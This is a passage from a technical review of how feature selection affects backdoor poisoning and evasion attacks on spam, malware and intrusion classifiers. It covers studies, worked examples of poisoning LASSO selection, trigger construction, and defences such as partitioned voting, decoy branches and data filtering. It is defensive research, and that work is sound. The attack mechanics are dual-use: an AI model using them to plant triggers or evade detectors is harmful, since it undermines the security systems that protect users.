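where $w_i$ is its weight and $c_i$ is the cost of manipulating it. Adding a feature to an app is usually cheaper than removing one, because removal may break the malware. If a permission has weight 0.6 and cost 0.2, its importance is 3. If a call to an operating system function has weight 0.9 and cost 0.9, its importance is 1, even though the classifier relies on it more.

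SecCLS selects features at random, but is less likely to select those with high importance. An attacker then has to change more features, each with less influence. Leaving out influential features can reduce accuracy, so a companion method, SecENS, combines several classifiers trained on different selections.

### Why protection from evasion may not carry over

Zhang and colleagues tested their method only against evasion, and Chen also designed SecCLS to make evasion harder. Neither set of experiments measured the success of a backdoor.

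Judging by their formulas, these methods could overlook the features that matter most for backdoors. If the mail-program code never varies in clean data, training on those data gives a classifier no basis for weighting it. SecCLS then assigns it an importance of zero, however easy it is to change. Deleting the code doesn't affect $S$ either, because changing it wouldn't help a spammer evade a clean filter, and it becomes dangerous only once someone has poisoned the data.

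Redundant features are a worse problem, because protection from evasion can be a reason to keep them. Suppose a classifier reads one column, which is +1 for malware and −1 for harmless files. An attacker can evade it by changing that one value. If the classifier reads two identical columns with weights of 0.5 each, changing one value brings the score only to zero, so the attacker has to change both. Zhang and colleagues' objective therefore favours keeping the copy, but the copy also creates the unused direction that made a backdoor possible in the earlier two-column example.

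Running Zhang and colleagues' method on poisoned data might give a better result. If the filter had already learned that code 88 means "legitimate", a simulated spammer could evade it by changing the code alone. The resulting low security score would favor deleting that column. This would work only if the simulated attack tried something close to the trigger, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

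Random selection may also weaken a trigger, since some of the combined classifiers would never use the column that contains it. Nowroozi (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, reports that randomising which features a server used, with sizes such as 50 and 400, was very effective against poisoned features in federated training on network data. That attack subtly undermined the model while its accuracy stayed high, but it may not have planted a trigger, so the result doesn't show that random selection would stop a backdoor.

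### Removing suspect features in stages

*A Three-Axis Stress Test* examined a model as the researchers removed features in successive steps. They used two datasets with the same columns, one derived from UNSW-NB15 and the other from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, each with 50,000 harmless flows and 50,000 attacks. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on the UNSW data, then tested it on held-out UNSW flows and on the CIC flows, which came from a different network.

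To find suspicious features, the researchers trained a single-threshold decision tree on each feature alone. They examined a feature more closely if its tree had an F1 score above 0.90. They repeated the test after each round of removals and also checked which features XGBoost relied on most. They did not automatically remove high-scoring features, since a feature may predict attacks well for good reasons.

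This check suits strong accidental shortcuts but would miss a rare planted trigger. In the office's poisoned data, a rule that labels messages with code 88 as legitimate and all others as spam has an F1 score of 0.671 for detecting spam, only slightly more than the 0.667 from labeling every message as spam.

The researchers sorted the suspicious features into three groups and deleted one more group at each stage.

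| Features removed | Features left | F1, same network | F1, UNSW to CIC | CIC attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum TTL | 36 | 0.9972 | 0.0488 | 96.6% |
| Also four packet-length features | 32 | 0.9972 | 0.0282 | 98.5% |
| Also server TCP flags and two TCP window sizes | 29 | 0.9966 | 0.8116 | 12.9% |

The score on the same network hardly changed, so testing there would not have shown that the first two models would miss nearly every attack on another network. Removing TTL alone was not enough, probably because other columns contained much of the same information. TCP window sizes, for example, also vary between operating systems.

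The study gives no cross-network score for the model with all 38 features, so it can't show whether removing TTL helped. The researchers also didn't test removing only the final group of three features, so the large improvement might have required all nine deletions or only the last three.

They hypothesize that the second stage made detection worse because packet lengths contain some information that is useful on any network. The difference is small, however. Out of 50,000 attacks, the first model caught about 1,720 and the second about 745, so both missed nearly all of them.

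The 29-feature model scored 0.8116, but a detector that called every flow an attack would score 0.667 on these balanced data. The model caught 87% of attacks but also flagged 27% of harmless flows, far too many for practical use. Its score is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the 29 features that gave the best result on the CIC data and then reported the result on the same data. Random forests trained on those features scored between 0.57 and 0.76.

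There was no such improvement when the researchers trained XGBoost on the CIC data and tested it on UNSW. With the same 29 features, its F1 score was 0.0730 and it detected only 3.9% of attacks. The researchers suspect that CIC's attacks, many of which are floods of traffic, led the model to rely on high volume, whereas many UNSW attacks produce little traffic. If so, choosing better features may not help, because the training data contain too few kinds of attack.

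These scores measure how well a model generalises to new data, not how well it resists backdoors, and the researchers planted no trigger. They did test evasion with the 29 remaining features, 23 of which they assumed an attacker could change. Moving attack flows 20% of the way towards the average harmless flow reduced XGBoost's F1 score on its own network from 0.997 to 0.619. The same 23 features would be obvious places to look for a trigger.

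### Tests of removal against backdoors

A direct test would be to remove features, plant a backdoor and measure how often the backdoor works. In *Securing ML-based Android Malware Detectors*, Marek describes a feature selection method for reducing vulnerability to backdoors, proposed in a project with NASK, a Polish research institute. The project compared attacks in ordinary and federated training and, according to NASK's *Wojciech Adamczyk* profile, led to a workshop paper in 2024. The public project page gives no attack success rates, so readers can't judge from it how well the method works.

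The clearest published result comes from the Android experiment described earlier. Tian and colleagues deleted rare features, which made the classifier only modestly harder to backdoor. They assumed that the attacker knew which features the detector used. Keeping those features secret might help, but they point out that an attacker who doesn't know them could plant several backdoors in different features. Some features, such as permission to read contacts or text messages, are so useful for detecting malware that an attacker can guess the detector uses them.

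*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* compared two insurance datasets, and the attack worked much better on the one with fewer features. One suggested explanation is that a trigger has to include more features when the dataset has more of them. If so, a dataset with more features would be safer, contrary to the 2019 advice. But the models also differed in complexity, and the datasets described different problems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of features.

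Other defences instead select features to help find poisoned training examples. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) groups training examples by their values in a selected set of features and looks for groups that seem poisoned. This reduced attack success by up to 90%, even when 5% of the data was poisoned. Severi and colleagues likewise searched for poisoned files using the 32 most important features. These results don't show whether a classifier with fewer inputs is harder to backdoor.

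### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would train the same kind of model on the same examples with four different sets of features. One set would contain every available feature, and the other three would be smaller sets of equal size, chosen by an expert, by an accuracy-based algorithm, and at random. Comparing the random set with the others could separate the effect of having fewer features from the effect of choosing them well.

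The researchers should also try adding three kinds of columns to the full table: constants that the attacker can set, copies that the attacker can alter separately, and independent noise. The constants and copies add unused directions, but the noise does not. If the theory about unused directions is right, the constants and copies should help the attacker more.

Researchers comparing feature sets should keep the model's settings, the false-alarm rate and the attacker's ability to change labels the same for every set. They should also allow the same effort for the trigger, measured by the changes the attacker has to make to a real file or packet. They should choose the features using clean data, so that a poisoned selector can't affect the result. Finally, they should reduce the attack's success rate by the share of triggered inputs that an untampered model misclassifies, because those errors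 are evasion and not an effect of the backdoor.

To test whether removing features helps, the attacker must be free to choose a new trigger for each set of features. Deleting TTL will always stop a trigger in TTL, but this doesn't show whether it helps against triggers in other columns. Pleiter and colleagues varied the trigger's features, its size from one to three features, and the poisoning rate, but they always gave the model the same columns. The poisoning rate also has to be low, because almost all their triggers worked at 3%, which would hide any benefit from removing features. It would be more informative to measure how many poisoned examples the attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate.

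If the attacker needs many more examples against the expert's set than against the random set, careful selection helps. If the two sets are equally hard to attack but harder than the full table, the benefit comes from having fewer columns. If the attacker needs no more examples against either set than against the full table, removing features has only moved the trigger to another column.

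## What can go wrong when features are removed?

An attacker who poisons the training data may influence which features an algorithm removes. Removing features may also make the classifier easier to evade or less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Poisoning the choice of features

An algorithm that selects features from training data reads the attacker's examples along with everyone else's. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested how much damage this allows. They attacked three embedded methods, each of which fits a linear score $f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ by minimising

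$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\left(f(\mathbf{x}_i)-y_i\right)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(\mathbf{w}).$$

The first part is the average squared error on the $n$ training examples. The methods differ only in the penalty $\Omega$:

| Method | Penalty $\Omega(\mathbf{w})$ | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | $\sum_j \lvert w_j\rvert$ | sets many to exactly zero |
| Ridge regression | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ | shrinks them all but rarely to zero |
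| Elastic net | $\rho\sum_j \lvert w_j\rvert + (1-\rho)\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ | sets some to zero and shrinks the rest |

With ridge regression, a designer who wants $k$ features keeps the $k$ with the largest weights.

A few examples can change what LASSO selects. It leaves the weight of feature $j$ at zero as long as

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-f(\mathbf{x}_i)\right)x_{ij}\right|\le\lambda,$$

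where $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value in example $i$. The left side measures how well the feature matches the errors that the other features leave. Suppose a column is zero in all 300 clean examples and $\lambda$ is 0.02. An attacker adds rows with a 1 in that column, zeros elsewhere and the label 1, and the model's score for such rows is about zero. Six rows raise the left side to 6/306, or 0.0196, and the column stays out. A seventh raises it to 0.0228, and LASSO selects the column. Rows with the opposite label can push a weakly useful feature out in the same way. If the feature's clean average is 0.04, six of them bring it down to 0.0196.

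Xiao and colleagues used a more elaborate attack to make the final classifier as inaccurate as possible. Their attacker starts with a few poisoned examples whose labels are fixed and trains the selector on them together with some clean data. The attacker then calculates how a small change to one poisoned example would change the selector's weights, and therefore the error on the clean data. After moving that example in the direction that increases the error most, the attacker retrains the selector and moves on to the next example, cycling through them until the error stops rising.

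The data were 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files, described by how often each of 114 keywords occurred. The researchers trained on 300 files and tested on 5,000, and repeated this five times. Adding 75 poisoned examples, which made up 20% of the training data, raised LASSO's error from about 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. Copying random training files and reversing their labels did much less damage.

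To measure the effect on the selection itself, they compared the top $k$ features before and after poisoning. If the two sets share $r$ of $d$ possible features, Kuncheva's stability index is

$$I=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

With $k=30$ and $d=114$, two random sets share about eight features on average, which gives an index of about zero. Sharing 19 gives 0.5, and sharing all 30 gives 1. Poisoning less than 5% of the data (at most 15 added examples) made LASSO's choices almost random. Ridge regression was more stable, and Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it spreads weight more evenly, so each training example has less influence on the ranking.

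Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily, but their experiment shows only that poisoning can make the selected features no longer resemble those chosen from clean data. The attacker was not trying to get any particular feature selected. They describe a targeted attack, in which poisoning leads the algorithm to choose features that are easy to manipulate, but do not test it. The training sets were also small, and a real attacker would have to build PDF files that produce the required keyword counts.

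The targeted version matters most for backdoors, and it may take the attacker no extra effort. If the office's spammer marks sales messages with code 88 as legitimate, the same messages give the filter a backdoor to learn and make LASSO more likely to keep the column.

### Does the attacker need to see the training data?

The PDF attack worked about as well when the attacker had only a substitute set of 300 files from the same source. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves that seeing the actual training data can sometimes make a large difference. For any number of poisoned examples and any two probabilities, such as 1% and 90%, there is a feature selection problem in which an attacker who sees the training data can change LASSO's choice at least 90% of the time, while one who knows only the distribution behind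 the data succeeds at most 1% of the time.

The proof relies on the fact that, with enough irrelevant features, a few will match the labels fairly well by chance. In the earlier example, a column whose clean average is already 0.019 needs only one poisoned row to enter the selection, while a column at zero needs seven. An attacker who sees the data can pick the column closest to the threshold. Without the data, the attacker has to guess which column to push, and can't push them all at once because the size of each poisoned row is limited.

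Deng and colleagues confirmed the difference on random data with 300 rows and 500,000 features. The results were similar on two genetic datasets, each with fewer than 200 patients and thousands of genes, and even an attacker who saw half of the rows could not identify the weakest feature. With images of handwritten digits, partial knowledge helped the attacker much sooner. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the digits being less noisy. PDF keywords may resemble the digits, since a keyword that is borderline in one sample of files will often be borderline in another. That would explain why the substitute data worked so well for Xiao and colleagues.

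Keeping training data secret can therefore help, but probably less against a backdoor. The attackers in these proofs and experiments succeed if they make any change to which features are selected. But someone planting a backdoor already knows which column to target, the one they can set, and only needs to add enough rows.

A designer can avoid the problem by selecting features without consulting the suspect data. An expert's decision to delete the mail-program code does not depend on how many messages the spammer has poisoned. A selection algorithm can run on a small set of trusted examples, although a smaller set contains more chance correlations, which lead to more mistakes even without an attack. Both approaches protect only the selection of features, so if the designer then trains on the poisoned data, the attacker can still use any column that remains.

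### Why extra features can make evasion harder

Suppose a detector looks for suspicious properties in a file, adds up their weights and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 5. One version reads two properties with a weight of 5 each, and another reads ten with a weight of 1 each. A malicious file with all the properties scores 10 on both, but the file's author has to hide only one property to get past the first version and five to get past the second.

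Having many features protects a classifier only if no single feature carries too much of the weight. If one of the ten has a weight of 5.5 and the others 0.5 each, the file still scores 10, but hiding the first property lowers the score to 4.5. Changing each feature must also take separate effort. Altering the TTL of one packet changes the maximum, mean and standard deviation together, so using all three gives little more protection than using one.

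Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, built this idea into training. For each training example, their method assumes that an opponent will delete the $K$ features that contribute most to the correct answer, by setting them to zero. The loss becomes

$$\max\left(0,\;1-y\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+s\right),$$

where $s$ is the sum of the $K$ largest contributions $y\,w_jx_j$. If one feature supplies a whole margin of 2, deleting it leaves a margin of zero and a loss of 1. If ten features supply 0.2 each, deleting one leaves a margin of 1.8 and no loss. Training therefore favours the second arrangement.

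The experimenters compared the new method with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier that looks for the widest margin between the classes. Both learned from just 50 emails. On Spambase, the new method made fewer errors with up to 50 of the 57 features deleted at test time, and also with none deleted. On one researcher's own mail, it made fewer errors until about 20 of the 185 terms were missing, after which both classifiers did no better than always choosing the more common class. These tests were less demanding than a real attack, because the experimenters deleted features at random and tuned both methods on emails with the same number of deletions.

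### Even weights in an Android detector

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tested linear classifiers against a deliberate attacker. They trained the classifiers on Android apps from the Drebin collection, which contains 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission or a web address.

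If an attacker changes $K$ such features, the average drop in score per change is at most

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}|\;\le\;\max_j|w_j|,$$

where $w_{(1)}, w_{(2)}, \ldots$ are the weights in order of size. The researchers therefore took an ordinary SVM and put an upper and a lower limit on every weight. The largest weight averaged 0.5 in the limited version, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary one.

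Both detectors were set to flag 1% of harmless apps by mistake, and the simulated attacker knew each detector exactly. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features per app. The limited version's rate fell that far only after 15 changes per app. Without an attack, the limited version detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

This protection did not require every available feature. The apps had more than a million features in total, and Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 that differed most between malicious and harmless apps, with no significant loss of accuracy. Spreading the weight among the remaining features made evasion harder.

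They also tried removing features according to what an attacker could do to them. One version of the detector read only the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. An attacker can add entries to the manifest but can't easily remove them without breaking the app. This version also used 10,000 features but detected markedly less malware when nobody was attacking. Features from the program code are easier to hide, but evidently contain information that the manifest lacks.

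Spreading weight evenly across features also has limits. When a simulated attacker changed many features of malicious apps to imitate harmless ones, the two became nearly indistinguishable. Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning method can separate them at that point, and that the designer needs features that are harder to manipulate.

Researchers disagree about whether classifiers with few features are easier to evade. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* also favours dense classifiers, which give weight to many features. *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (Wang, Liu and Chawla, 2014) instead recommends LASSO's penalty, even against attackers who change only a few features. For a linear score, the answer depends largely on how the attacker is limited. If the changes can total at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker does the most damage by changing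 only the feature with the largest weight, and the score falls by up to $\varepsilon\max_j|w_j|$. If the attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the score can fall by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, which LASSO keeps small. Adding or removing items in an app is closer to the first case.

### Swapping one feature for another

Deleting features can also leave an attacker with substitutes that the classifier doesn't use. If a spam filter keeps the word "money" but drops "cash", a spammer can replace "money" with "cash" and send essentially the same message. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) studied swaps of this kind, including misspellings such as "claerance" for "clearance".

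The simulated spammer starts from an ideal message and looks for the least altered version that passes the filter. It can test only a limited number of versions, and gives up if even the least altered one requires too many changes. Replacing a word with an equivalent counts as a smaller change than deleting it, because the message keeps its meaning.

Four kinds of classifier were trained on emails from the company Enron, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. The number of words that gave each classifier its lowest error tended to be higher when the spammer was trying to evade the filter. Error could rise more sharply when the spammer could easily substitute one word for another. A designer who uses ordinary mail to choose the number of features will therefore tend to keep too few.

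Another remedy, besides keeping every synonym in its own column, is to merge equivalent words into one feature that records whether any of them appears. In Li and Vorobeychik's tests, this often beat earlier methods designed to resist adversaries on the Enron emails, but did relatively poorly on another spam collection. They also tested an approach that combined LASSO's penalty with a simulation of the spammer's response, and it had the lowest error in all their tests. It used more features as the simulated spammer became more capable.

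Merging might also help against backdoors. If "money" and "cash" have separate columns and usually appear together, a poisoner could use one without the other as a trigger. After merging, a message with one of the words has the same value as a message with both, so the classifier can't learn to treat them differently. But Li and Vorobeychik tested merging only against evasion, and it requires the designer to know which features are equivalent.

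Limits on weights might also restrict a backdoor. Suppose a malicious app scores 1.8, and any score below zero passes as harmless. If poisoning gives one trigger feature a weight of −2.5, that feature alone gets the app through, but if no weight can go below −0.5, the trigger needs at least four features. Demontis and colleagues did not poison their training data, so their results don't show whether this would work in practice.

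### When a redundant feature improves accuracy

A feature can be strictly redundant and still help a classifier trained on too little data. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows how, using a linear model with more features than training examples. The core features $\mathbf{z}$ fully determine the target, and the spurious feature $s$ is redundant because it is a combination of the core features.

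In their smallest example, the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many linear models fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does for linear models. Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2. With $s$, it can give $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2.

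Because $z_2$ was zero in training, neither model learned anything about it directly. But the model with $s$ predicts $z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$, which indirectly gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$. The table shows the predictions for a new example with $z_1 = z_2 = 1$, whose true value is 4.

| $\alpha$ | Prediction with $s$ | Error with $s$ | Prediction without $s$ | Error without $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
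| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Removing $s$ makes the model worse whenever $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4. In general, removal hurts if the spurious feature and the target are related similarly in the directions that training covered and those it missed. Khani and Liang prove that removal can increase the error even when $s$ and $y$ are independent in both the training and the test data, so the correlation between them is not enough to determine whether removal hurts.

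Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In a second example, the model gives a core feature and two spurious features a weight of 2/3 each. Removing one of the spurious features raises the other's weight to 1. Jacobs and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the TTL bits from an intrusion detector and it came to rely on other shortcuts.

Khani and Liang then tested three tasks with real data. In the first, a network identified the left digit in a pair of handwritten digits, and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. In the second, it judged whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The third task was to detect toxic comments, and the spurious features were identity terms such as "gay" or "black". The image tasks had 1,000 labelled training examples and the comment task had 500.

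| Task | Accuracy with the spurious feature | Same, at its worst value | Accuracy without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 92.7% | 47.3% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Lipstick | 83.5% | 66.7% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 74.9% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Removing features lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between groups. Accuracy rose from 33% to 59% for celebrities with earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95% to 84% for those with both.

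The "worst value" column comes close to measuring evasion. It gives the accuracy when someone sets the spurious feature of each example to whichever value harms the model most. Changing the feature can't affect a model that doesn't use it, so models without it scored 14 to 45 points higher on this test, while losing about one point of ordinary accuracy. For a security classifier, that would usually be a good tradeoff.

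Self-training recovered part or all of the lost accuracy. The full model first labels a large number of unlabelled examples, and a second model learns from those labels without access to the spurious feature. This might also help a designer who wants to delete a column that an attacker could use, since a trigger there would not reach the final model. Khani and Liang did not test self-training on poisoned data. In the digits task, the accuracy gap also shrank as labelled data grew, so removal may reduce accuracy less for malware detectors trained on hundreds of thousands of files.

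### Does keeping only causal features help in new conditions?

One principled way to remove shortcuts is to keep only features that influence the outcome. Smoking can cause lung disease, for example, whereas a cough medicine prescription results from the disease and may depend on local medical habits. A model that relies on causes should in theory keep working when conditions change.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models that used every available feature with models that used only the causal ones. They trained the models in one domain and tested them in another, on 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In all 16 tasks, they found that the models with every feature were more accurate in both the original domain and the new one. Using only causal features did not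 reduce the accuracy lost between domains.

Specialised causal learning methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. Algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or chose features that worked no better. Nastl and Hardt also checked that their findings held up if they had misclassified some features.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes the implications of this result. Several causal features related to the outcome differently across domains, while some non-causal features were stable, so it is unsurprising that models with all the features did better. On this view, each feature's stability should have been checked before it was included in the original experiments, and the results show that the assumptions behind causal prediction did not hold in these data.

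That is a fair criticism of the theoretical conclusion, but it doesn't justify keeping only features that look causal. It supports choosing stable features instead, which requires data from several domains. Stability in clean data also doesn't protect against an attacker. For example, the office's mail-program code would look stable if every other office also used code 12.

The intrusion detectors in *A Three-Axis Stress Test* gave the opposite result in one direction, where removing more of the suspicious features greatly improved detection on a new network. Those features probably reflected how researchers had set up a test network, whereas many of the non-causal features in the social and medical tables describe real circumstances that persist from place to place. Removing an artefact of data collection is therefore more likely to help than removing every feature that isn't a cause.

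Nastl and Hardt had no attacker in their tests, and Khani and Liang considered only changes to a feature after training. Neither study poisoned the training data, so their results measure the harm from removing features but not how much removal protects against a backdoor.

### The same columns under evasion and poisoning

The detector with ten equally weighted properties shows how an extra feature can protect against one attack and assist another. Suppose malicious files in the clean data have all ten properties and harmless files have none, so the columns are identical. Suppose also that the attacker can hide any of the first five properties but none of the others.

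If the training data are clean, the attacker has to hide all five properties to bring the score down to 5. An attacker who can also poison the data adds malicious files that lack only the first property and labels them "harmless". Any classifier that fits both these files and the clean data will pass a malicious file once the attacker hides that one property.

| Columns the detector reads | Changes needed after clean training | Changes needed after poisoning |
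|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Only the tenth | evasion impossible | evasion impossible |

Reducing the detector's ten columns to one can make it much safer or much easier to evade, depending on which column remains. Selecting columns by accuracy doesn't favor the safer one. A designer who trusts the training data but doesn't know which properties an attacker can hide would do better to keep all ten.

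## What can be done when the features have to stay?

The ten-column detector was easy to backdoor because one classifier read every column and could learn an exception for files that lacked the first property. The designer could instead train ten small classifiers, each on a single column, and label a file malicious if more than half of them classify it that way. A few poisoned files without the first property would then have little effect, because the other nine classifiers don't read that property and would train on only a handful of wrong labels among many correct ones. The attacker would again have to hide five properties to evade detection.

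### Models that vote on separate features

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents a defence with a guarantee, called feature partition aggregation. The designer divides the features into groups that don't overlap, trains one model on each group using every training example, and takes the models' most common answer. A change to one feature can then affect only one model's vote, whether the attacker makes it in the training data, in later inputs or in both.

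The number of columns an attacker can control without changing the answer is at least

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{c_1 - c_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $c_1$ is the number of votes for the winning answer and $c_2$ the number for the runner-up. The term $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula divides by two because each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up.

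Suppose 11 models vote 8 to 3 that a file is malicious. The gap is 5, so $r$ is 2. A trigger in two features changes at most two votes, so the verdict is still malicious, at worst by 6 to 5, or by 7 to 4 if one model reads both features. A trigger in three features could reverse the verdict, but only if three different models read them. A unanimous vote of 11 models guarantees protection only against triggers of up to five features, and the Windows malware triggers described earlier used eight or more. Withstanding eight would take a unanimous vote of 17 models.

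The guarantee doesn't depend on the poisoning rate. Hammoudeh and Lowd had in mind data from several sources, such as a network of sensors, where someone who controls one sensor can rewrite a whole column.

All the models train on the same labels, so in the worst case a single false label could change every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe two extensions that handle false labels. One gives each model its own share of the training examples as well as its own columns. The other gives every model all the examples but only a share of the labels, and the model treats the rest as unlabelled. With either extension, a false label affects at most one vote, but each model has less to learn from.

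The gap in the guarantee matters less than it seems for a backdoor, because the models are fixed after training and a trigger in two columns can still change only two votes. False labels can help the attacker only by changing how the models vote on files without the trigger. The designer can check for that with trusted test files.

The protection reduces accuracy because each model has fewer features. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two tabular datasets, predicting temperatures to within 3°C from 128 features and house prices to within 15% from 352. The ensemble's answer was the median of its models' predictions, for which a similar guarantee holds. In the table below, "features withstood" is the number of features an attacker could control with at least half of the test predictions still guaranteed to be correct.

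| Models | Weather, accuracy | Weather, features withstood | Houses, accuracy | Houses, features withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 0 | 88.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 85.3% | 2 | 84.6% | 1 |
| 11 | 82.5% | 3 | 78.5% | 2 |
| 21 | 76.1% | 4 | 65.5% | 3 |
| 31 | 67.1% | 3 | 57.7% | 2 |

With more than 21 models, the groups were too small for the models to predict well, and the protection declined along with the accuracy. Across ten random divisions of the weather data's columns among 11 models, an average of 70.6% of predictions were correct and safe against any two features, but only 19.4% were safe against five. Pictures were harder to protect. On CIFAR-10, withstanding 13 altered pixels took 115 models and reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 62.4%.

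Splitting the columns also loses any information that lies in a combination of columns from different groups. In the exclusive-or task, two models with one input each would do no better than guessing. The method therefore works best on redundant tables, where each group contains enough information to classify by itself. This redundancy makes voting possible, although it is a weakness when a single model uses every column, because it creates unused directions.

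How the columns are divided also matters. If three models use the maximum, mean and standard deviation of TTL respectively, editing one packet can change three votes, but only one if a single model uses all three columns. For tables, Hammoudeh and Lowd divided the columns at random. A designer who knows which features an attacker can edit could do better by giving them all to one model. In the Windows malware data, any trigger built from the 17 editable features could then change only one vote. This requires the same knowledge as deleting those features, but the detector can still make some use of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test malware or network traffic, so the loss of accuracy there is unknown.

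### A decoy for the trigger

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an image network learn the trigger in a small branch that they later remove. They add the branch before training, and it runs from the input almost directly to the final classifier, alongside the much deeper main network. Poisoned pictures are simpler to learn than ordinary ones because they share a trigger, and simplicity bias leads the branch to pick up the backdoor first. Early in training, the branch had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the main network.

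The main network would eventually learn the trigger too, so the training has to keep the two apart. The combined prediction for a picture $x$ is

$$P(x) = w_o P_o(x) + w_h P_h(x), \qquad w_o = \frac{E_o}{E_o + E_h}, \qquad w_h = 1 - w_o,$$

where $o$ is the main network, $h$ is the decoy, and $E$ is the entropy of a branch's prediction, which is high when the branch is unsure. If the main network's entropy is 0.9 and the decoy's is 0.1, the main network gets 90% of the weight. This gives it a chance to learn easy clean pictures that the decoy has already mastered.

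It would have the same chance to learn the poisoned pictures. Zhu and colleagues therefore add four terms to the loss, which push the branches towards different internal features and predictions, and keep the decoy on the course it took in the previous round. These terms reduced the average attack success rate over five attacks from 91% to 0.5%.

In a larger test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 network, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 94.5% to 0.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. In a separate timing test, training took about a quarter longer than usual.

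Zhu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the trigger to defeat it.

| Attacker's aim | Success without the defence | Success with it | Clean accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make poisoned pictures slow to learn | 99.99% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Keep the trigger out of the decoy | 99.84% | 0.01% | 94.2% |
| Make poisoned and clean pictures look alike inside the network | 80.84% | 1.90% | 90.0% |

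These attackers had the clean data and knew the network's design, but they could not interfere with the victim's training. They tuned their triggers on their own network, and the tuning did not carry over to a network that the victim trained from scratch. An attacker who tuned a trigger against many training runs might do better.

The decoy also has to be the right size. One attack, WaNet, warps the whole picture slightly instead of adding a mark. WaNet succeeded 1.3% of the time when the decoy had two processing blocks, but more than 80% of the time when the decoy had one or three. An attack that gives each picture a different trigger showed a similar pattern. Zhu and colleagues give a rule for choosing the size from the main network's design, but a defender who doesn't know what the attack is can't easily check that the rule has worked.

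It is unclear how well a decoy would protect a malware or intrusion detector. The main tests poisoned 10% of the data and others went down to 1%, but some of the malware attacks needed only 0.005%. A trigger that rare may be slow to learn, even if it is simple. Useful columns in a table can also be as simple as a trigger. For example, a decoy in an intrusion detector might learn a useful threshold on packet size, which would then be lost when the designer discards the decoy branch.

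### Filtering out suspicious training examples

A trigger in poisoned data nearly always appears with the attacker's label. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* uses this correlation to clean the training data of text classifiers. The defence scores how strongly simple features of the text are associated with each label, and removes examples containing features whose scores are far above the rest. It was nearly perfect against attacks that insert words or sentences, and reduced the success of other attacks significantly but less completely. If the trigger is a style of writing, for example, there may be no single word that every poisoned example contains.

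The method also works only if ordinary features are less strongly linked to the label than the trigger is. In the office's mail, all 100 messages with code 88 are labeled "legitimate", where chance would give about 50, a difference of 10 standard deviations. But a sales word that appears in 2,000 messages, 1,900 of them spam, is 40 standard deviations above chance, so removing the messages with the strongest associations would delete genuine spam first. Ranking features by the share of their messages that have the same label would put the code at the top, along with every rare word that happened to appear in only a few messages, all with the same label.

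Intrusion data would probably cause the same difficulty. In UNSW-NB15, the TTL features already predict the label very well, so a planted trigger would be hard to find among them. A trigger made of several common values, none suspicious alone, would be even harder to find.

### Repairing a finished model

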